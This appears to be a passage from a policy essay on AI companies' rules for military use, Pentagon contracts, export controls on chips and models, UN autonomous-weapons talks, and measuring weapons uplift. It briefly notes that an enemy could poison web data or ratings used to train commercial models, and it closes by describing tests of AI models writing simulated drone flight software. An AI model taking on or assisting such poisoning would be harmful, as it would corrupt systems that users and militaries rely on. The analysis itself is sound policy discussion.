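Critics complain that these bans are vague, and OpenAI has said the same of its own. When it removed the words "military and warfare" in January 2024, it explained that the old wording left unclear whether useful projects were allowed, such as work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new wording was not much clearer. According to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, a company spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others covered all military uses apart from weapons development.

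Supporters can reply that a ban would clearly cover most weapons projects, such as a missile guidance program, and that companies can answer questions about the rest. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers, government agencies and others who are unsure whether the Llama terms allow their project. This reply works better for hosted models than for published ones. A company that hosts its model can settle a doubtful case for a customer and reword its policy for everyone else, but a published model's licence may pass to several recipients in turn, and each has to interpret it.

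Another objection is that companies enforce their bans selectively. Mistral forbids military content on its platform, yet AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) reports that defence work brings in 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that choices about how defence customers use the technology "are not our business". This may not break Mistral's policy, which does not cover products that run on a customer's own servers. But it means the ban falls mainly on people who use the ordinary service, so a private individual who asks Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, about drones faces a stricter rule than a defence ministry.

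Quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to a similar distinction at OpenAI, calling it disingenuous to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming to have no part in weapons. A company could answer that a government is accountable in ways that an anonymous account holder is not, and that the company can negotiate safeguards with a known customer. That is a fair reason to treat the two differently but not to keep the exceptions private, because outsiders can't tell whether a company applies its rule consistently unless they know whom it has exempted.

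The most serious objection is that private companies end up making public policy. Voters can't remove the people who write a usage policy, and those people can change it with little notice. Biddle (2024), in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, reported that OpenAI's ban on military use disappeared within a few days of the new year. In its list of revisions, OpenAI describes that update as making the policies clearer and giving more guidance on each service, without mentioning the military.

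Supporters answer that a company that refuses to help with a weapon decides only what its own staff and computers will do. Every business does this, and the law still applies to whatever the company permits. This answer is convincing when customers can go elsewhere, but weaker when only a few companies offer the best models and they all refuse the same work. A country under attack might then be unable to get these companies' help with air-defence software, even though its parliament had voted to pay for it and no law forbade it.

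## The view that companies should supply their own country's armed forces

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, thinks American technology companies have been apart from the country's armed forces for too long. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), he dates the split to a dinner at the Pentagon in 1993, where the deputy defence secretary told contractors to expect deep cuts. Over the next two decades, dozens of defence firms merged into five large ones, while younger software companies sold to consumers. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, complains that a generation of founders talked about lofty purposes "merely to build photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces".

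People who hold this view want AI companies to work for their own country's armed forces, on weapons as well as paperwork, and to leave most of the limits on that work to the law. Many of them would profit from this. Nine AI firms that the Bulletin examined had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, and their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The arguments for this view may still be right, but the financial interest is a good reason to check them carefully.

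### The case for supplying the armed forces

Supporters usually cite rival states first. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026, using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Frank Kendall, who spent decades at the Pentagon, told the Bulletin that armed forces adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, so the task is to manage it. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, says investment in defence technology helps deter unnecessary wars. Deterrence is a better argument for missile defence than for a chatbot that sorts maintenance records, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

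Supporters of this view also think an elected government should have the best tools available. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's own platform, such as not being able to use it inside an email inbox, so a willing supplier alone might not have closed the gap. The appeal to democracy does address the complaint that private companies make public policy through their usage policies. If voters dislike what the army does with AI, they can replace the government, at least when they know what the army is doing.

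Armed forces must also obey the law of war, which forbids indiscriminate attacks on civilians and can make commanders criminally responsible for crimes they should have prevented. An anonymous customer has no commander who can be held responsible in this way. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, relied partly on this argument when he opened the company's models to the US military. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote that countries are responsible for using AI in line with international law, but he did not explain what Meta would do if a country broke that law.

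Finally, a company that takes part can influence how the military uses its model. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside officials. Fortune (2026) quoted a policy expert, Samir Jain, who pointed out that US agencies may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers. OpenAI then agreed with the Pentagon to add wording to the contract that rules out deliberately tracking Americans with bought data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

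*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how closely four AI companies work with the US military, based on contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies' agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, and a clause in OpenAI's lets its engineers work within combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars. The government blacked out the whole of OpenAI's section on oversight. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the papers cast doubt on the limits these companies claim to have set. Engineers who work beside officers may restrain how they use the model, or may only help them get more out of it.

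### How OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their rules

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, told Biddle at the time that the change seemed to put legality ahead of safety. The following week, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at Davos that the company had begun working with the Pentagon, NBC San Diego reported. Two years later, OpenAI signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits.

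Meta went further in November 2024 by opening Llama to US defence and security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, although its published policy still banned military use. Oracle was using the model to help technicians repair aircraft. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that China and other competitors were racing to build open models, and that the world would settle on an open standard whether or not America took part.

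In 2018, the year it decided to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google pledged not to build technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It dropped this pledge in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing its new principles, says that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. It does not mention weapons. Google now promises to weigh benefits against risks case by case and to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law". This allows much more than the old pledge, since international law permits most weapons.

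In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks in February 2026, and Google reportedly did so in April. On 1 May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight suppliers for such networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". The approval covers secret data and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

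Anthropic was missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from that dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals.

| Company | Terms for armed forces | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
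| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Supplies classified networks, Palantir's Maven battlefield system and the Pentagon's general AI platform |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly without a veto over operations | Supplies classified networks and the general platform |
| xAI | Contract of up to $200 million; the released papers have no oversight section | Supplies Maven and the general platform |
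| Meta | Exception to Llama's military ban for US agencies, some allies and their contractors | Not among the eight suppliers named in May |
| Anthropic | Refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Fighting the Pentagon in court; had lost about 90 per cent of its classified work by September |

The general platform, GenAI.mil, offers chatbots to military staff, and more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's and xAI's models joined Google's there in August. Most use of the platform is probably office work, whereas Maven helps officers recognise targets.

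### Two-tier terms

Most of these companies now have two-tier terms, which ban weapons work for the public but allow it, within limits, for governments the company has chosen. Meta's policy, for example, prohibits military use of Llama but exempts American agencies and contractors and, NDTV reported, similar users in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Lockheed Martin may therefore use Llama for military work that the policy forbids to a Brazilian defence company.

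Whether it is consistent to ban weapons work for the public but allow it for armed forces depends on the reason for the ban. If a company bans it because it can't tell who is asking, an exception for a known government makes sense, as it did for Mistral's defence customers. Most countries treat weapons themselves the same way, letting soldiers carry some that private citizens may not own. This is the best defence of two-tier terms, and it seems strong enough to show that the companies aren't simply being hypocritical.

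The argument for exempting a company's own armed forces from a ban on military use fails if the ban rests on the model's reliability. Khlaaf objected to military use of language models because they are biased and make things up, and a model will still make things up when the user is the company's own military. The company would need evidence that the military has tested the model properly for the particular job. A developer who objects to killing as such has even less room for exceptions.

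The choice of governments is also hard to justify by the law of war alone. If compliance were the test, a company would examine each army's record under that law and withdraw the exception from any that broke it. In his post, Clegg instead appeals to American values and the country's "closest allies". That may be a sensible way to choose military partners, but it is a judgement about foreign policy that Meta's other customers may not share.

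Governments may press for fewer limits once they have an exception. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The request is understandable, since a chatbot trained to refuse questions about explosives would be of little use to a bomb-disposal team. OpenAI says it rejected this wording and the final contract omits it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then retracted this within hours. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without the complete contract.

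### What AI firms told a Pentagon employee

The companies in these disputes are unusually large and famous. Bowne (2023) asked a wider range of American AI firms what they thought of the Pentagon as a customer for his University of Adelaide doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. He invited 370 firms whose products might have a defence use. Executives and managers at 111 of them completed an online survey, and he then interviewed 15 of these respondents, including seven chief executives. The firms ranged from tiny start-ups to some of the world's largest technology companies, but about 84 per cent counted as small businesses.

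About 65 per cent of the firms were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, 11 per cent were uncomfortable to some degree, and the rest were neutral. A larger share, 76 per cent, at least somewhat agreed that they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. Nobody disputed that ethics mattered to their company, but this is not very informative because an executive is unlikely to say otherwise.

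None of the interviewees called military use an absolute deal breaker. One, from a large firm, said it would gladly supply general tools such as translation and computer vision but would probably stop at products with a uniquely military purpose, likening the first to cars and the second to tanks. Several people from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable with lethal use even under human control. This partly conflicts with Bowne's conclusion that ethics was a minor factor, although most interviewees did accept lethal use. Interviewees worried much more about intellectual property, and one said that giving the government unlimited rights to their firm's technology "would absolutely be a deal breaker".

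These findings suggest that AI companies don't generally recoil from the military, but they probably overstate the companies' enthusiasm. Bowne worked for the Defense Department and told participants so, which he acknowledges almost certainly affected the research. Around 77 per cent of the firms had already carried out a defence contract, and companies opposed to working with the Pentagon had little reason to answer 73 questions about selling to it. He also finished the thesis in February 2023, more than two years before the Pentagon's awards to the big chatbot companies. A firm that expected its software to help analyse images might answer differently after seeing language models used in a war.

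### Combat testing, allies and foreign customers

Commercial developers test their models mainly for civilian work, where mistakes usually do less harm than in combat. In November 2023, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most AI products then available were not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Supporters can point out that models have improved a great deal since, and that Pentagon rules require realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract repeats this requirement.

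The rules are easier to apply to a missile than to a chatbot. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the military might not buy a language model as a weapon, even if officers use it to find or rank targets. Developers also keep updating their models, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon's policies were lagging behind the technology, and Michael agreed that the one on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

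The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that American forces used Maven in strikes on Iran that involved 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He said it helped them make better decisions faster. That may be true, but secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing its errors with those of officers working without it. On the first day of the war, an explosion at a school in Minab killed at least 165 people, and a US official told the Associated Press that the strike was very likely American. There is no public evidence that AI caused it. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he did not know. If a company can't find out what its model did, supplying the military gives it little chance to correct mistakes.

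Supplying allies raises a further difficulty because they do not all fight in the same way. The Daily Herald reported that American technology companies helped Israel to track targets in Gaza and Lebanon while the number of civilians killed soared. The increase does not show that the technology caused the deaths, since an army may also change its orders or accept more risk to civilians. But a company that justifies its sales by citing the law of war cannot assume that an ally, or its own government, obeys that law.

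Loyalty to one's country and the defence of democracy are also somewhat in tension as reasons for this view. If every company should arm its own state, a Chinese developer has the same duty to China's army as an American developer has to the Pentagon. Google and OpenAI avoid this conclusion by appealing to democratic government, but then a company's duty depends on how its country behaves, and a change of government could weaken that duty.

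Foreign customers may wonder whose side their supplier is on. OpenAI's added wording protects only "U.S. persons and nationals" from surveillance with its models. Clegg recommended the worldwide spread of American open models because it would serve the "strategic and geopolitical interests" of the United States and its closest allies, which is unlikely to reassure a ministry in any other country. That ministry could run Llama on its own computers, where Meta couldn't see how it was used, but with a hosted model it would have to trust the company hosting it.

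A few of Bowne's interviewees saw lethal use as a risk to their commercial business, and one expected the commercial market to become off-limits. But 63 per cent of firms in the survey disagreed or strongly disagreed that defence contracts might harm their business. However, Bowne asked American sellers rather than their foreign buyers, and did so before those buyers could switch to a free Chinese model such as DeepSeek's R1.

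## The view that public law should set the limits

Meta chose which foreign governments could use Llama for military work, a decision many people would rather leave to public officials. These people also don't want the military customer to decide alone, because an army has little reason to write strict rules for itself. The company selling the AI wants the sale to go ahead, and the people a weapon may kill have no say in the contract.

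A law also binds every supplier, whereas a company that refuses on principle to write guidance software can lose the order to a competitor. The title of a post on autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, sums up the view that public law should set the limits: *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

People who favour public law want two different kinds of it, export controls and limits on weapons. Export controls restrict who may obtain a technology, usually to keep a country's own forces ahead of its rivals'. Limits on weapons, such as those in a treaty, would restrict what any army may build, including the country's own. A government can want one without the other. On 19 November 2026, the United States tightened its controls on foreign access to AI chips, and two days later it helped to prevent negotiations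 on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

### How export controls work

Export control laws require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Many of the entries on these lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology since 1996. Members agree on entries by consensus, but the arrangement is not a treaty, so each state has to write the entries into its own law. China is not a member. Russia is, and it has reportedly blocked many new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the United States and some European countries have added controls of their own.

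The United States lists dual-use items on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, meaning technical knowledge. An exporter compares its product with the technical descriptions, then checks whether the control applies to the destination. The State Department runs a separate munitions list for items designed for military use. Most commercial software matches no entry on either list, and companies can send it to most countries without a licence.

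Governments can't list in advance every ordinary product that might end up in a weapon, so they also use catch-all controls. These cover unlisted items when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or officials tell it of one. The American rule on military end use covers almost anything under US jurisdiction going to Russia, but only certain products going to China. Military end use includes building an item into a weapon or using it to help develop, maintain or operate one. An exporter "knows" of a use if it is aware that the use is highly probable, so it can't protect itself by not asking.

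The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 also combines a list with a catch-all, and national authorities issue the licences. An unlisted item needs a licence if the authority tells the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether a licence is needed. The European definition of military end use is narrower than the American one. It covers parts for weapons and equipment for making them, but does not mention help with operating weapons.

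Both systems leave out most published software. American rules exclude software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including code on a public website. A note to the European list has much the same effect. ArduPilot's maintainers therefore don't need an export licence to put their code online, although they know armies download it. A licensing office would also have trouble with such a case because it judges a particular recipient, and anyone can download from a public page.

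The exclusion has exceptions. The United States still controls files that a 3D printer or computer-guided machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even after someone has posted them online. In principle, it could treat published guidance software the same way. But the code that steers an attack drone may also steer a delivery drone, whereas a gun file has no other use. Encryption software is also a discouraging precedent, because the government controlled it tightly until the 1990s and then lifted most of the controls after a long public dispute.

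### From model weights to rented chips

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the United States tried to control AI models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, on the control list under 4E091. It exempted published weights, in keeping with the exclusion for published software, so a company could have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would have given away their most valuable product for that reason, but the exemption would have helped those that already published their weights.

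The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau began to withdraw it and said its officials were not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry for weights remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

Meanwhile, officials concentrated on chips. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. Sales of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States, and the buyer had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to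 companies with Chinese parents. But a Chinese company could rent computing power from someone else's data centre in, say, Malaysia, without receiving a chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024.

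Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several linked buildings. The control also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer long after buying its chips. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks the risk of diversion is high. They don't need one if the chips are for an American company and they meet reporting rules.

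The bureau justifies the rule partly by the danger that rivals will use AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". But the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and hardly at all on what it does. A Chinese hospital group that rented enough chips would be covered along with an arms maker, while a shopping site's recommendation system is exempt. Relying on headquarters makes the rule easier to apply, because a data centre operator can look up a customer's parent company more easily than it can find out what a model is for. But the rule would barely affect drones like the one in the workshop example, because an engineer can train an object detector on a single graphics card. It is better suited to slowing the development of large models that might help with many weapons.

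The November rule also deleted the US control list's entry for model weights, including those of finished American models, although the United States now licenses the chips that a Chinese company might use to train its own.

### Sending a vision model abroad

Suppose a company in Colorado sells a model that counts cattle in drone photos. A survey firm in Kazakhstan wants a copy to run on its own aircraft. Before sending the file, the company has to work out whether American export rules require a licence.

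The first question would be whether the model is published. The rules apply because the company sells copies under contract, but they would not if it had put the weights on a public website for anyone to copy.

Next, the company would check the munitions list and the Commerce Control List. The munitions list would cover a model designed to guide a missile, but not one designed for cattle. The company would need to read the Commerce Control List more closely, because in January 2020 the bureau added a temporary entry for programs that let a user train a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. The company sells a finished detector without training tools, so it would probably conclude that the entry doesn't cover its product. It should also check any encryption in the package, which has its own rules.

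The company then has to look at the destination and the customer. Kazakhstan is not under a US arms embargo, but it borders Russia, and traders in Kazakhstan have passed Western goods on to Russia. The company would check the survey firm, its owners and any freight or payment agents against the government's lists of restricted parties. If any of them is listed, the company could need a licence even for a cattle counter.

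End use is harder to establish. The company can ask for a written statement, but it also has to notice when the answers don't make sense. A cattle surveyor has no obvious reason to want a model that recognises armoured vehicles at night, or to pay through an unrelated firm in a third country. Under American guidance, exporters should resolve such "red flags" before shipping. If the company learned that the surveyor would pass the model to a Russian drone maker, it would need a licence, which the government would almost certainly refuse.

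If the Kazakh army openly asked for the model to help it spot tanks, the company would probably not need a licence. The American catch-all for military end use applies only to certain countries, and Kazakhstan is not one of them. The European one would probably allow the sale too, since it applies only where there is an arms embargo. Export law would therefore permit work that OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage policy might forbid. Governments designed these controls to keep technology from particular countries and weapons programmes, and they mostly don't object to other armies having better weapons.

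How the company delivers the model also matters. If the survey firm uploads its pictures to a server in Colorado and receives only the counts, the model stays in the United States, and American officials have generally not treated such remote use as an export of the software. The company must still obey sanctions. If the company instead sends a copy and later discovers that the customer gave it to an arms maker, it must stop supplying updates and support, but it can't get the copy back.

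### Keeping commercial models out of targeting

Export controls would not stop the company from selling its model to the Pentagon, and some critics want limits on that kind of sale too. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that commercial foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, should perhaps be kept entirely separate from military systems. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal.

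They think policymakers have worried too much about chatbots that might help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about software that helps armies find people to attack. Militaries call this work ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance).

Khlaaf and colleagues begin their argument with training data. Companies train commercial models on personal information scraped from the internet or bought from brokers. Information gathered to sell advertisements can also show where someone lives and whom they know, which is useful to an intelligence service. Models retain some of this information, and researchers have extracted training data by studying a model's answers. An army, including a hostile one, could therefore use a commercial model to learn about the people in the model's training data. Khlaaf and colleagues add that no one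 has a reliable way to remove this information from a model, and that attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's data can make that data easier for an attacker to reconstruct.

Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military has used to select and locate targets in Gaza. All three rely on personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues link them to a heavy civilian death toll, and acknowledge that none is a foundation model. The examples are good evidence of what can happen when an army relies on error-prone predictions about individuals, but they don't show that a chatbot gives an army personal data it could not get elsewhere. American agencies can already buy such data from brokers. And a model that only recognises tanks needs no personal data, so removing that data would leave much of military targeting unaffected.

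The security argument is more persuasive. Engineers who build military and safety-critical systems are supposed to be able to trace every part to its source. Nobody can do this for a commercial model trained on billions of web pages and rated by many contract workers. An enemy could plant misleading material on websites that developers are likely to copy, or tamper with the ratings, and the buyer might never find out. The US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

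Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want governments to require traceability for all military AI and to treat personal information in training data as a security risk. They would extend export limits on personal data to cover models trained on that data, and restrict what intelligence agencies may obtain through third parties. They also ask whether armies could build their own models that don't rely on commercial ones, but admit that these would still make mistakes and could leak data. The Pentagon has since done the opposite, approving eight commercial suppliers for its classified networks.

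They are also sceptical of the controls that Washington was considering at the time. They point out that almost no model had passed the 10^26 threshold, and that developers can match a large model's abilities with less computing power. The largest models have since passed the threshold, but the second point still holds. They also argue that restricting weights is futile because outsiders can copy a model by training another on its answers. This goes too far, because such copying takes time and money and usually produces an imperfect copy, whereas someone who obtains the weights has the model itself.

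### Military limits and civilian research

Scientists have another reason to want a legal boundary between civilian and military AI. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that the gap between civilian and military AI is so small that governments may start to treat ordinary research as a military secret. Governments might restrict publication or stop researchers from travelling, and university laboratories that take defence money might have to work under classification rules. The group includes neuroscientists at Harvard and a specialist at the US Army War College.

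The proposed solution is to regulate weapons according to how they behave. A system would face extra oversight if it both relied on machine learning in a way that brings the typical risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and contributed to decisions about lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervised it. A targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert would qualify, but the same object detector would not qualify if a university used it only to count cars.

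This definition is wider than the usual one for autonomous weapons, which covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. It would probably cover Maven, even though officers still make the decisions. But it leaves out older weapons such as naval mines, which critics say the American definition would include. The drawback is that armies would have to admit how much a system contributes to a decision, and an army that wanted to avoid oversight could describe almost any targeting software as a tool for storing and organizing information.

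Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected governments to extend their controls on AI hardware to software and algorithms. The United States has so far done the opposite by deleting its entry for model weights. It is still reasonable to fear such controls, because officials who see a sudden military breakthrough may restrict research first and work out the details later. The exclusion for published software currently protects most open research, but a government could narrow it.

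The European Union's detailed law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor supplies or uses them. An army that uses a vision model to find targets does not have to follow the Act, although a factory that uses the same model to monitor its workers may have to. The developer of a general-purpose model still has duties under the Act if it also sells the model to civilians. The main reasons for the exclusion, given in the Act's preamble, are that member states remain responsible for national security and that public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. But states have not agreed on any international rules specifically for AI in weapons.

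### UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement with 128 parties. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and supporters want to add one for autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

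Supporters had reason for optimism before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to finish a year earlier. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes some of these as only open to negotiating.

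*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed in the last days of the conference. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three the text promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and did not mention prohibitions.

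A group of government experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks states that want one will have to look elsewhere. He is probably right that waiting will not be enough, since Russia and the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

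Unlike export controls on software, a treaty banning autonomous weapons would apply to a finished weapon wherever its code came from, so nobody would have to trace an open-source autopilot through thousands of downloads. But it would miss much of the reuse of civilian software. Pilots flew the drones in Operation Spiderweb remotely, so the ban would presumably not have covered that attack.

### Delay, inspection and rivals who stay outside

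Critics say public law moves too slowly for AI. The UN talks have been slow, mainly because they require consensus, but export rules can move much faster. The November chip rule took effect three days after officials filed it, and the public could comment only afterwards. A catch-all control can also cover a new product without a change to the list. National governments can therefore act quickly, but the next administration can drop a rule just as quickly, as happened with the control on model weights.

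Inspection is a harder problem, because inspectors can count missiles but may not be able to tell what a drone will do after its next software update. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some attack drones can switch between modes in which a person authorises the strike and modes in which the AI carries it out. An inspector who saw such a drone in its supervised mode would learn little about how an army would use it in war. A traceability law of the kind Khlaaf and colleagues propose would help a government check its own suppliers, but not its enemies.

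Rules may still have some effect even if nobody can check compliance. The CCW banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995 without creating an inspection system, and armies have largely avoided them since. Companies and officers in law-abiding countries might refuse to work on a banned weapon, and a whistleblower could report one. But blinding lasers were never very important to armies, whereas a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio link is extremely useful.

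Rivals who refuse to take part are a problem for both kinds of law. If an American company can't sell a vision model abroad, a Chinese company may supply one, and China is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Controls work best on products with few suppliers, such as advanced chips, but smugglers and middlemen get around even those controls, as Western parts in Russian drones show.

A treaty without the main military powers would bind mostly countries that were less likely to build the weapons. Its supporters point to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW. The landmine ban changed the behaviour of many armies. But Russia never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend their borders against Russia. Those countries would find it hard to give up autonomous drones while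 Russia was building them.

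## How much do commercial models help in building weapons?

A ban on weapons work can exclude a charity that clears mines, and an export rule can delay the sale of a cattle counter. These drawbacks may be acceptable if AI models help weapon builders a lot, but not if the builders could do almost as well without them. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person or group can do with a model than without it.

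Open-source advocates have their strongest case if uplift is small, because restrictions would then do more harm than they prevented. Those who want AI developers to forbid weapons work need the uplift to be large enough to matter. Those who want companies to supply the armed forces need this too, though less obviously, because an army that gains little from a model loses little when the company refuses to sell it. If the uplift is small, supporters of public law would have a reason to control chips, motors and explosives rather than models.

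Uplift can be measured by giving two similar groups the same job, letting only one use the model, and comparing the results. Hardly any such evidence exists for conventional weapons. Safety researchers have concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Vals AI did not establish how effective the models in its study would be in a real weapon.

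Most tests measure what a model can do alone, rather than uplift, which is how much it adds to what people could already do without it. In the academic project *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), AI wrote the software for a drone control station from scratch, whereas earlier stations of the same type had taken years of manual coding. This saved the researchers a lot of work, but free control stations were already available, so a weapon builder who only needed a working one would have gained very little.

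### Drone software in simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests in which five AI models wrote flight software for a small simulated drone. Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and the weaker Sonnet 5 are Anthropic's own models, and Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Each model worked alone from a written brief and had up to fifteen test launches per trial for dropping a payload and up to twelve for the other tasks. After each launch, it received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight and could then revise its code. Conditions changed between launches, so a model could not succeed by memorising a single scenario.

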